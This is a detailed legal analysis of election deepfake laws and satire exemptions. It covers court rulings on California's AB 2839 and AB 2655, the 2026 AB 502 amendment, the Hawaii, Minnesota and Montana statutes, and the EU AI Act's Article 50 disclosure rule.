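The satirists had good examples of satire being taken seriously. Alliance Defending Freedom and Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say Donald Trump retweeted a Babylon Bee article headlined "Twitter Shuts Down Entire Network to Slow Spread Of Negative Biden News", apparently believing it. USA Today consulted 15 sources before concluding that a Bee story about a court overturning Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's death was satire.

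The state had also weakened its own case. It had argued earlier that a voter who saw the Harris video could have thought it was real. But when the judge later asked whether AB 2839 covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 29 August 2025), Judge John Mendez agreed with the satirists that the law covered their work. He reasoned that the parody adverts "falsely appeared authentic" because AI had reproduced the politicians' voices. This reason is weak, because an impression can sound exactly like Harris while the words make it plain that she never said them. A realistic voice affects whether listeners know that the recording is synthetic, but they may still recognise the joke. Mendez had a stronger reason in the evidence he cited that ordinary people had taken such videos as authentic.

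### Why strict scrutiny applied

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that treat speech differently based on its subject or the opinion it expresses. Such a law must usually pass *strict scrutiny*, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the means that restrict speech least. Both sides accepted that AB 2839 had to pass this test.

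Mendez found that the law discriminated in three ways. It discriminated by content because it applied to speech about candidates, officials and voting. It discriminated by viewpoint because it prohibited fakes that would harm a candidate but allowed those that would help. For example, it could prohibit a fake video of Harris confessing her incompetence, but not one of her pulling a child from a river. It discriminated by speaker because broadcasters and candidates who made fakes of themselves had easier rules than other people. Mendez wrote that people like Kohls were "categorically barred", which is an overstatement, since satirists could also use a disclaimer, though he also found that the disclaimer was no real help to them.

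California compared its law to those against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez thought AB 2839 went much further than either. Defamation law protects people whose reputations have been harmed, while AB 2839 also covered likely harm and extended to a candidate's "electoral prospects". Fraud requires somebody to rely on a lie and suffer for it, and AB 2839 required neither. The Supreme Court had also recognised in 2012 that the Constitution can protect even deliberate lies.

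The number of possible plaintiffs troubled Mendez most. Under AB 2839, a viewer of the Harris video could have sued Kohls even without believing it. Mendez wrote that the law let almost anyone act as a "censorship czar", and he saw a risk that malicious lawsuits would frighten people out of lawful speech.

### Less restrictive means

Mendez sided with the state on one part of the test, accepting that political deepfakes endanger elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. The state's examples included robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which an AI imitation of Biden's voice told people not to vote.

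California lost because Mendez thought it had less restrictive ways to protect elections. Victims could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or breach of copyright. The state could limit its ban to false speech that actually interfered with voting or intimidated voters, or to false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could allow only candidates harmed by the speech to sue. It could also pay for public education about AI, or rely on fact-checking and people answering false speech with true speech.

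The New Hampshire calls, California's clearest example of harm, fit this reasoning well. A narrow law against false voting instructions would cover them without affecting the Harris parody.

Other alternatives on the list are less convincing. A defamation case rarely ends before polling day, whereas AB 2839 gave urgent requests priority in court. Mendez also accepted expert evidence that X's Community Notes and Grok were already correcting misinformation on a large scale. But Grok can apparently also produce misleading images, since its logo was on early copies of the Albanese picture.

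California's expert had testified that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for a government to counteract. Mendez answered that the state had to show that the alternatives would fail, and that it had not tried them before "jumping to complete censorship". Daniel Lyons welcomed this part of the decision, and argues in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* (2025) that private corrections are constitutionally safer than giving the state power to police truth. That is probably true, but the corrections may not reach the people who saw the fake.

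The state also argued that the court should uphold AB 2839 if its lawful uses outweighed its unlawful ones. Mendez rejected this argument because a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time the state applies it.

### Vagueness

Mendez found a separate fault under the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires laws to be clear enough for people to know what they prohibit. Nobody can reliably say what is "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects. His example was a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders, which could help the candidate with supporters but hurt them with everyone else.

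The state's lawyer refused to say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, which was the strongest evidence that the law was vague. Newsom had announced on the day he signed the law that it made the video illegal. If the state could not say whether he was right after nearly a year of litigation, Kohls could hardly have known whether the law covered his next video.

### "Kill the joke"

Mendez then considered the disclaimer that satire had to carry. He wrote that in many videos, text of the required size would fill the whole screen. He concluded that a compulsory disclaimer for parody or satire "would kill the joke."

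This is doubtful as a general claim about comedy. Kohls himself had labelled the Harris video and most of his other political videos "parody". A short label that he chose evidently didn't ruin them, though 11 compulsory words in giant type might have. The Ohio State experiments suggest that humour flags can reduce false beliefs, although they tested no real jokes. Mendez did not discuss such evidence. He based his conclusion on a legal presumption that speakers know better than the government what they want to say and how to say it. On that view, making a satirist add even a true statement restricts speech.

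Mendez had been more open to labels in October 2024, when he first blocked the law. In a passage quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, he wrote that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster." By August 2025 the state had offered to drop the size rule and keep the disclaimer, but Mendez rejected this too. With the rest of the law gone, the disclaimer rule would have applied only to satirists and candidates who made fakes of themselves, not to people who posted serious fakes to deceive voters.

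Mendez's final order is narrower than his criticism of the law. It bars the attorney general, the secretary of state and those acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. It does not mention other satirists or bind private citizens who might sue them. Anyone who sued would still have had to persuade a judge that Mendez was wrong.

### Why AB 2655 fell under Section 230

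A federal court struck down AB 2655 under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, without ruling on satire or free speech. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws.

The satirists and platforms argued that holding a platform responsible for failing to remove a user's video gives it a publisher's liability for that video, because deciding what to carry or remove is what a publisher does (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). California replied that the deepfakes were lies that caused real harm and that the First Amendment did not protect them. That reply answers the free speech objection but not the Section 230 objection, because Section 230 can protect a platform even when the First Amendment does not protect what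 its user said.

Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs at a hearing on 5 August 2025. The two sides then reached an agreement, which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) made binding. The state promised not to enforce any part of AB 2655, including the removal, labelling and reporting duties, against platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The judge did not decide the constitutional objections.

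Kohls would have benefited from this ruling even if his video had been a malicious forgery. But Section 230 protects platforms, not their users, so it gave him no defence against a lawsuit under AB 2839.

### California's best case: the copy without a label

California could make its strongest argument about Musk's repost, which left out the parody label on Kohls's original post. The state had an interest in protecting people who saw only the repost, whether or not Kohls was honest. A disclaimer shown throughout the video would have remained visible in Musk's repost and in any screenshot. A later correction might never reach the same viewers.

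Research published since the ruling gives this argument some support. In the Pelosi experiment, a fact-check did not immediately repair her reputation, which fits the claim that deepfakes are "sticky". But the Bristol experiments are also evidence against disclaimers, because many viewers relied on a confession they knew was fake. A complete ban would avoid this problem, but it would restrict speech even more.

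Mendez's ruling answers only part of the argument. He dealt with corrections by placing the burden of proof on the state, and he had good reason to think AB 2839 was too broad. But he mentioned republishers only to show how many people could be sued. He did not consider whether a state could penalise someone who deliberately removes the label from a joke and presents it as real. Such a rule would not force the satirist to say anything, so the objection that a required label kills the joke would not apply.

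It would rarely help, though, because many people who strip a label, like the cousin who cropped the helicopter picture, don't intend to deceive. Someone who believes a fake is real doesn't act with malice either. Musk defended the Harris video as parody, which suggests he wasn't trying to pass it off as genuine. AB 2839 had the same gap because it also required malice. It therefore made satirists add a large disclaimer, partly because of what other people might do with their work, but didn't apply to most of those people.

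Civil liberties groups wanted to go further in protecting people who share synthetic media. In a joint letter quoted by the committee, EFF and the First Amendment Coalition argued that the law must distinguish people who create such media from those who only pass it on. They added that the Constitution protects parody "regardless of whether a person gets the joke". This is a persuasive defense of the satirist's rights, but it does not help voters who mistake the parody for a real recording.

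### The law as amended in 2026

The legislature passed a bill to make AB 2839 easier to defend while the litigation was still under way. Gail Pellerin, who wrote AB 2839, introduced the new bill, AB 502, in February 2025. It stalled that September, after Mendez's ruling, and senators revived it in June 2026. It passed the Senate by 30 votes to 9 and the Assembly by 61 to 17, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026). The California Assembly Elections Committee's *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026) listed it on 1 September as awaiting the governor's decision, and Newsom signed it on 19 September. It took effect immediately, in time for the midterm elections on 3 November.

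The full text in GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) changes most of the features that Mendez criticised.

| | AB 2839 in 2024 | After AB 502 |
|---|---|---|
| Period before an election | 120 days | 30 days |
| Period afterwards, for elections officials and equipment | Up to 60 days | 38 days |
| Likely effect of the content | Harm to a candidate, or to confidence in the result | "Material" to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election |
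| Satire | Exempt only with a disclaimer | Exempt with a disclaimer, or if a reasonable person would understand that it is satire |
| Size of the disclaimer on video | At least as large as any other text | At least 4% of the screen's height or width, whichever is less |
| Who can sue | Any recipient, candidates, committees and elections officials | The person depicted, candidates, committees and elections officials |

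Kohls posted the Harris video 102 days before the 2024 election, inside the old period but well outside the new one. A copy posted in the last 30 days before the election could still break the law.

The new size rule is much easier to satisfy. On a standard video 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, 4% of the height is about 43 pixels. The disclaimer has 65 characters, and if each is about half as wide as the type is high, the sentence is roughly 1,400 pixels wide. It would fit on one line, or on two in an upright phone video, and leave most of the picture clear.

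The law can now cover flattering fakes too, because a fake can be "material" to a vote whether it helps or harms the candidate. This addresses much of the complaint about viewpoint discrimination. But the law still singles out speech about elections, so it will probably have to pass strict scrutiny again. It also looks hard to predict which fakes will count as "material to a voter's electoral decisions", for much the same reason that Mendez found the old wording vague.

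The new exemption for recognisable satire seems to matter mainly when viewers recognise a joke but think the recording is real. The law covers only content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record, and most people who see that a video is satire will not take it for one. Some viewers of the DeepTomCruise clips, however, may have thought they were watching Tom Cruise himself fooling about.

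It is also unclear whether a judge should consider the video alone or the whole post. If only the video counts, Kohls's label makes no difference, and his post and Musk's copy must be judged the same way. If the whole post counts, the original could be lawful satire while the copy is not. AB 502 bans removing disclosures, but the ban refers to those on candidates' fakes of themselves and does not mention the satire disclaimer.

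Pellerin told colleagues that only people depicted in a fake could now sue, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Elections* (2026). Under the text, ordinary viewers can no longer sue, but any candidate or committee taking part in the election still can. A satirist might therefore face a lawsuit from a politician who does not appear in the joke.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supported AB 502. But when the Senate committee examined an earlier version in July 2025, it thought the wider satire exemption might not be enough, because the bill still put conditions on speech that could qualify as parody. Mendez's order bars enforcement of "AB 2839" against the three satirists, and it is uncertain whether that protects them from the amended law.

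Newsom also signed a bill to extend a 2019 deepfake law, as LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026) records. The law, which will now last until 2031, restricts deceptive recordings of candidates in the 60 days before an election unless they carry a notice of manipulation. Berman, who wrote the law, called it "the floor" and urged Congress to do more.

### The appeal

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025. The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and its opponents answered on 11 March. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which also represents Kohls in a case against a Minnesota law, says the answer defends the ruling on AB 2655. The lawyers argue that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 and that, in any case, the law violates the First Amendment and would push platforms to remove too much.

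The institute lists no decision after the March brief. At the hearing on 28 August 2026, Pellerin said the legal challenges were still "being worked out", while Berman complained that the courts had "thwarted" his efforts. If the Ninth Circuit overturns the judgment on AB 2655, the state's promise not to enforce the law will end automatically. The courts would then have to decide the free-speech questions that Mendez left open.

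## Election deepfake laws in Hawaii, Minnesota and Montana

California's first law let satirists publish realistic fakes of candidates only with a prescribed sentence in large type. Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), had a similar rule. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* (section 609.771) mentions neither satire nor disclaimers. The Montana Legislature's *An Act Regulating the Use of Deepfakes in Election Communications* (2025) exempted satire completely but did not define it.

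| | Hawaii | Minnesota | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as deceptive | A digitally made "advertisement" that would lead a reasonable viewer to believe somebody did or said something they did not | A fake so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, made mainly by technical means | AI or other synthetic content that a reasonable person would take for real, or that gives a fundamentally different impression from the original |
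| Required intent | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Knowledge or reckless disregard that it is a deepfake, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Intent to injure a reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter"; the sponsor knew or should have known it was a deepfake |
| Time window | From February of each election year to the general election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and once absentee voting starts | Within 60 days of the start of voting |
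| Disclaimer | Protects the publisher | None provided for | Protects the publisher |
| Satire | No exemption without the disclaimer | No exemption, but federal courts have held that a labelled parody is not a deepfake | Exempt |
| Penalty | Petty misdemeanour for most first offences; fines; private lawsuits | Usually up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine; state and local candidates forfeit the nomination or office | Civil penalties at first; up to two years in prison after a third finding; private lawsuits |
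| Status | Blocked permanently in January 2026; case settled in May | In force; lawsuits pending | In force, except against one political committee and its treasurer |

Under each definition, the main issue is whether a reasonable person would believe that the scene happened. Whether that person would see the joke matters only indirectly. The disclaimers in Hawaii and Montana also dealt only with authenticity. They had to say that the content was altered and showed something false, but, unlike California's sentence, they did not have to say that it was satire. Someone could read such a notice on a parody and conclude that it was a forgery whose maker had been forced to disclose it.

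### Hawaii: the risk of changing a vote

The Babylon Bee challenged Act 191 in June 2025 together with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics and religion to about 7,500 followers on Facebook and 2,700 on Instagram. O'Brien opposed the re-election of Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, and planned to post AI-generated pictures of him. One would show Green holding a sign reading "Free speech is cancelled", another would show him with a sign saying that jokes need labels, and a third would show Donald Trump endorsing him. She did not post them because she was unwilling to add a disclaimer and did not want to risk prosecution.

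The disclaimer had to be at least as large as the largest other text in a picture. To comply, O'Brien would have needed a notice with letters as large as those on Green's sign. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay visible throughout, and in an audio recording it had to be spoken at the beginning and the end. Anyone who altered existing material also had to cite the originals. Judge Shanlyn Park repeated the California judge's remark that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". That objection is more convincing for a notice this size than for labels in general.

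Act 191 applied to people who distributed deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or of changing how people voted. The state did not have to prove that anyone had believed the fake or changed their vote. This threshold is very low because anyone who campaigns against a candidate hopes to change votes. Park contrasted the Act with defamation and fraud laws, which typically require actual harm, and called the risk "speculative and unquantifiable".

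She also found the standard unconstitutionally vague. Satirists would have to estimate a joke's effect on an election before posting it. Officials would then make their own estimate and might be harsher on jokes about candidates they liked.

The law was broad in other ways too. Hawaii defined distribution as conveying information "by any means", and its lawyer conceded that this included a direct message seen by one person. The law also covered media made with "digital technology", an undefined term that could include minor edits to a photograph. If the transport minister had been a candidate in Hawaii, Act 191 might have covered even the screenshot that a follower of Tarmac Tatler sent to a family group chat.

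Hawaii argued that the law did not cover the Bee's work because a reasonable viewer could not believe something presented as satire. Park replied that people had mistaken the Bee's articles for news. She thought O'Brien's pictures would "easily meet" the test because they looked remarkably like Green. But even a perfect likeness of a governor is hard to believe when he is holding a sign that says "Free speech is cancelled". Trump's endorsement is a better example because that picture need not look absurd. At this stage Park had to decide only whether the law *arguably* covered the pictures, so her conclusion does not depend on the weaker example.

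Park accepted that Hawaii had a compelling interest in honest elections. Act 191 still failed strict scrutiny, as California's law had, because she thought the state could have used less restrictive methods. It could have answered false speech with true speech, taught people to recognise fakes, or enforced its existing laws on defamation and election fraud.

The state's expert said deepfakes are too "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to work. The satirists' expert disagreed, saying the same arguments apply to written misinformation, a view consistent with the Irish experiments comparing deepfakes with text. Both experts thought education would help, and the state's expert objected mainly to its cost. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. The evidence for education is weaker than the experts' agreement suggests, because advice on spotting false news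 had almost no effect in the Pelosi experiment.

Unlike the California judge, Park did not find that the law favoured one viewpoint on its face, since it covered any fake that might change votes, including a flattering one. She expected it to favour one in practice, reasoning that nobody would sue over a fake that helped them. But Act 191 let any candidate "likely to be injured" sue, so an opponent could have sued over a picture like the one that made Jasmine Crockett's crowd look bigger.

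On Friday 30 January 2026, Park permanently barred state officials from enforcing the law, whose election-year restrictions would have begun the following Monday. Her order is broader than the California order, which protects three named satirists. But it binds only officials, not the private organisations that Act 191 also allowed to sue on behalf of voters. The two sides settled the case in May.

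### Minnesota: a label that cost Kohls his case

Minnesota makes it a crime, during certain periods, to share a deepfake without the consent of the person shown if the intent is to injure a candidate or influence an election. The definition excludes fakes that depend mainly on a human impersonator, even if they deceive people.

Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody, sued in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Elon Musk's unlabelled repost of it on X. To bring a case in federal court, each needed *standing*, the right to sue, which here meant showing a credible threat of prosecution.

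Kohls's challenge to Minnesota's law failed because he had labelled his video. The YouTube post was marked "PARODY" and carried a notice that sounds or visuals were "significantly edited or digitally generated". Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in January 2025 that the law did not cover such videos, and the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in February 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) relied on a phrase from defamation law, reasoning that viewers could not reasonably interpret a labelled parody "as stating actual facts".

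Kohls also argued that the law would discourage others from sharing his work and so reduce his income. But users had shared the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he offered no evidence that the law had deterred anyone.

In a petition for rehearing, his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title but not in the video itself. They argued that the law considers only how realistic the video is and makes no exception for accompanying text. The wording partly supports them, since the definition describes a recording and not a post. But people always see a recording in some context, and someone who has just read "PARODY" is less likely to believe it.

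The Eighth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). The defeat still helps satirists, because putting a word in the title is a much smaller burden than Hawaii's very large notice. But it doesn't fully protect them. State courts would hear any prosecution, and they do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state law.

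Franson did have standing, because her copy of the video had no label. State officials argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even without one, but their own expert testified that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. Colloton also cited evidence that a sitting governor and a US senator had thought the video realistic, presumably Gavin Newsom and Amy Klobuchar, who both objected to Musk's post. Their objections suggest that they expected other people to be fooled, which is weaker evidence than an example of someone who was fooled.

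The courts still refused to suspend the law for Franson. She had waited more than 16 months to ask, and she had voted for the law in 2023. Franson replied that the legislature had amended the law in 2024. Colloton wrote that the amendments altered only the timing and the penalties, but they also changed what a defendant must know. The 2023 version covered people who "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake, whereas the current one requires knowledge or reckless disregard. This change narrowed the law, so it would not have helped Franson.

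No court in the case has decided whether the law is constitutional. Franson's lawyers had hoped the appeal would give guidance on that question, but Colloton replied that the court does not give guidance it doesn't need to decide a case. The lower court can still rule on the law's constitutionality, and it can reconsider Kohls's standing if he produces more evidence.

The state will have less expert evidence when that happens, because Provinzino excluded the entire declaration of Jeff Hancock, a professor who had said that true speech could not counteract deepfakes. Hancock had used ChatGPT to prepare the declaration, which cited an academic article that did not exist.

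### When someone else removes the label

Under the Eighth Circuit's reasoning, a court examines the label as well as the video. Kohls and Musk posted the same recording, but only Musk's copy, which lacked the label, was arguably a deepfake. California's amended law leaves it unclear whether a judge should consider the video alone or the whole post, but in Minnesota the federal courts have in effect considered the whole post.

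Suppose the transport minister were a candidate in Minnesota and absentee voting had begun. Tarmac Tatler's caption includes the words "AI-made satire", so the account would probably be safe. The cropped picture on the town forum has no such caption and looks like a press photograph, so a court could treat it as a deepfake. The cousin who posted it would not necessarily be guilty, because the screenshot in the family chat had already lost the caption and the AI label. The cousin may have sincerely believed the picture was real, and failing to check is not always reckless. The political page that added a false news report would be in more trouble, but only if whoever ran it knew or suspected that the picture was fake.

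A person who is fooled by a synthetic picture and shares it as news has probably committed no crime, but a person who gets the joke and shares it without a label may have. The second person knows the picture is synthetic and, during a campaign, may well hope that ridicule will cost the candidate votes. Minnesota does not require an intent to deceive. In their defense, they could say they expected everyone to see the joke, and so did not know they were sharing something a reasonable person would believe. This might succeed, but few people would want to test it in a criminal trial. Franson, who said she shared fake videos of politicians "for comedic or satirical effect", was in roughly this position.

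The rule is fairer to the original satirist than California's or Hawaii's. It does not prescribe the label's wording or type size, and a satirist who has labelled a joke is not responsible for somebody else's unlabelled copy. But it does little for the people on the forum, who were misled by someone who probably also believed the image was real.

### X Corp. and the right to sue

X brought its own case against the Minnesota law in 2025, arguing that the law violated the Constitution and conflicted with Section 230. *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (internetcases, 2025) explains that the court paused the constitutional claims while Kohls's appeal was pending but let the Section 230 claim go ahead.

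On 2 December 2025 Provinzino dismissed X's Section 230 claim because X lacked standing. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) reports that X had not shown that the law could harm it. According to FindLaw, Provinzino thought X was unlikely to share deepfakes with reckless disregard or to try to influence an election. A platform that only hosts millions of posts rarely has the state of mind the crime requires.

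Like Kohls, X lost partly because the law seemed unlikely to apply to it. Provinzino did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law, so her ruling does not contradict the one against California's AB 2655, which placed duties directly on platforms. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* points out that she also did not rule on X's free speech claim. After the Eighth Circuit refused a rehearing, the court put Kohls and Franson's case on hold for possible coordination with X's.

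### Montana: pride flags and pronoun buttons

In the Montana case, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent voters mailers that used AI-altered photographs to attack legislators' records. Some showed politicians with pride flags and oversized buttons displaying their pronouns, to criticise votes on gender-related bills. Another showed money flowing from a petrol pump, to criticise a vote for higher fuel taxes. Two of the lawmakers shown with the flag and button were running in Republican primaries, according to Drew in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

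Three candidates complained to Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, who wrote to tell the committee he was investigating. The committee and its treasurer, the former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued on 6 May 2026, with Matthew Monforton as their lawyer.

On 20 August, the day before a court hearing, Gallus announced that he would dismiss the complaints. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), a press release from the committee's side, quotes his finding that the "humorous or outlandish images" fell "squarely" within definitions of satire. The mailers had no deepfake disclaimer, but he told KTVQ that "based on the satirical nature of the speech involved, it wasn't required" (*Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*).

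Gallus considered what kind of images these were, and his published reasons do not mention whether voters had recognised the joke. The petrol pump is plainly a cartoon idea, and the huge pronoun button is a fairly clear sign of mockery. The picture of a legislator waving a pride flag is less obviously satire, because legislators do wave flags and a voter might have thought the event happened. Montana's exemption covers any deepfake that "constitutes satire or parody", so such a picture could be lawful even if many people believed it. This protects satirists better than Hawaii's law did, but only if the regulator agrees that the work is satire.

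The disclaimer would have been easy to fit on the mailers, since printed notices need only be in bold type of at least 12 points. Its wording is harder to accept because it must say that the image depicts "speech or conduct that falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Readers who saw that sentence below an attack on a real vote might think the vote was invented too. In the labelling experiments by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people were similarly less likely to believe true claims when the accompanying image had an AI label.

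### Judge Watters's order

Judge Susan Watters ruled for the committee on 16 September. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a lawyer's summary of the case, reports that Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not make the lawsuit pointless. One of the committee's lawyers had noted that the promise covered only those three complaints, not future mailers.

Watters held that the law restricted speech according to its content and viewpoint, and that it was too broad to survive strict scrutiny. The clause most open to the charge of viewpoint discrimination defines a deepfake by its maker's purpose, which must be either to damage the reputation of the candidate or party shown or to "otherwise deceive a voter". The state could meet this requirement by showing that a critic meant to damage a reputation, but for a flattering picture it would have to show an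 intent to deceive. A mailer that put a pride flag in a legislator's hand as an insult would therefore be easier to prosecute than the same picture sent by an admirer.

Her order is a preliminary injunction, which protects the plaintiffs while the case continues, so MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes the law as "likely" to violate the First Amendment. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order stops the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee, which allowed them to run the adverts they had planned for the general election. Watters limited the order to them because of *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that restricts orders protecting people who are not part of a case. Another committee that sent identical mailers could still have faced a complaint.

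Even without the injunction, the law would rarely apply to reposts. It restricts people and groups "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor a deepfake. It apparently wouldn't cover a voter who photographed one of the mailers, cropped out the committee's name and posted the picture online without being paid.

The time limit is also badly worded. The ban applies "within 60 days of the initiation of voting", which the committee's lawyers describe as the 60 days before voting begins. On that reading, the ban would end just as people started to fill in their ballots. The wording could also include the days after voting begins, which would make more sense.

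### The laws at the 2026 midterms

More than two dozen states had passed laws on election deepfakes by the end of 2025, but fewer could fully enforce them in November 2026. Hawaii's officials could not enforce their state's law at all, and Montana's could not enforce theirs against the committee that the complaints were about.

The known attempts at enforcement came from politicians, not voters who said they had been deceived. In Montana, the complaints led to an investigation and then to the promised dismissals. In Texas, Vikki Goodwin reported adverts by her opponent, Dan Patrick, to the police. The adverts came down, but it is unclear whether her report was the reason, and the report does not show that they were illegal.

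Gallus announced his decision four months after the first Montana complaint, and by then the primaries were over. The Texas law applies only in the last 30 days before an election, so a four-month inquiry there would end well after the votes had been counted.

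## The European Union's disclosure rule and its exception for satire

The European Union's AI Act applies in every member country. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required people who make deepfakes professionally to disclose the use of AI. Satirists may use a less intrusive label if the satire is evident. The rule does not cover people who make deepfakes for fun, or anyone who only shares someone else's. The EU has no general ban on deepfakes of politicians, even near an election.

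### Marks for machines and labels for people

The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, puts separate duties on two groups. *Providers*, such as OpenAI, develop AI systems and offer them under their own name. They must ensure that everything their systems generate is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as artificial. *Deployers*, such as broadcasters, political parties and working comedians, use AI systems professionally. If they make a deepfake, they must tell viewers that AI generated or altered it.

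A deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, because people must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. For example, only software could read the watermark on the pictures of Zohran Mamdani with Jeffrey Epstein, although CBS News called them "clearly watermarked."

The exception for satire limits only the deployer's duty. OpenAI has to mark a satirist's video in the same way as anyone else's.

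The two duties also have different starting dates. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. Deployers got no extension. They also had little time to prepare, because the Commission published its final guidelines less than a fortnight before the duties began, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

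Deepfakes made before 2 August need no label. The German TikTok video that portrayed Friedrich Merz's government as fixing the price of petrol dates from 2025, so its makers could apparently repost it today without a label.

### What counts as a deepfake

The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events and that somebody is likely to mistake for real or true. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A scene that breaks the laws of nature and cannot mislead anybody falls outside the definition. The Commission's examples include elephants driving cars and a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

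Most of the American state laws refer to a "reasonable person". For deepfakes, the Commission tells deployers to consider not an average viewer but everyone they could reasonably expect to see the content, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. Content that would fool only those people may still count as a deepfake. A European publisher would have to take into account the grandparents who, the consultant Zach Henry said, might not recognise a White House meme.

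In the EU, a joke needs a label if it looks real enough, whatever its maker intended. Montana's law applies only if the deepfake's sponsor meant to damage a reputation or deceive a voter. The setting also matters in the EU, because content may not count as a deepfake if its expected audience doesn't take it for fact. This is why ordinary special effects in a film need no label.

The rule can also apply to Americans. A deployer outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees that people in the EU will see its work, and the Commission gives posting a deepfake on the open internet as an example.

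### When satire is "evident"

The European Union's disclosure rule is lighter for deepfakes in an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work". Their makers must still disclose the use of AI, but only in an appropriate way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

The European Commission defines satirical works by their purpose, which is to criticise society, politics, business or public figures through humour such as irony, mockery or pastiche. But a sincere purpose is not enough, because the satire must also be evident to the people who see it. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the exception strictly and to exclude anything whose nature is "potentially unclear or ambiguous to the audience". Three things help to make satire evident:

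- a style typical of satire, such as exaggeration;
- a venue that people associate with satire;
- what the audience expects to see there.

If a deepfake both informs and entertains, the Commission treats it as informative, and it needs the standard label.

Its example of evident satire is an altered picture that puts a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock that politician's decisions. Its counterexamples include pictures of celebrities doing things they never did, with no satirical purpose. The picture of Malia Obama kissing a woman comes close to this second kind, since it had no identifiable target of ridicule.

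The song that a conservative group gave James Talarico would probably qualify for the exception, because the apron and parody lyrics make the mockery plain. The clip of a man swearing at Jacinta Allan probably wouldn't, because it used real news footage and a news broadcaster's format. The fake clip of Chuck Schumer repeating a real quotation is partly informative, so it would need the full label even if viewers found the grin funny.

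The two tests can be hard to reconcile. A work needs a label only if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful to somebody, yet it gets the lighter label only if its satire is evident. A work can meet both tests with the same viewer, who might recognise a comic sketch but believe that the politician agreed to appear in it. But a picture may count as a deepfake only because it would fool some elderly viewers, and those viewers may also miss the joke. The Commission doesn't explain how many people must recognise satire for it to be evident.

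The satirist first judges whether the exception applies. A national authority can then disagree, on its own initiative or after a complaint from anyone. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "evidently" means.

### Where the label goes

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, contains the practical instructions. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. A satirist who doesn't sign can label work another way but may have to prove to an authority that the method is adequate.

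| | Ordinary deepfake | Evident satire |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The letters "AI", preferably with "generated" or "modified" | The same |
| Placement | In the picture, or laid over it so that it seems to be | May be beside the picture, or in accompanying notes or credits |
| Timing | When a viewer first sees it; in a video, at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals | When a viewer first sees it, for long enough to notice |
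| Action by the viewer | None | None |

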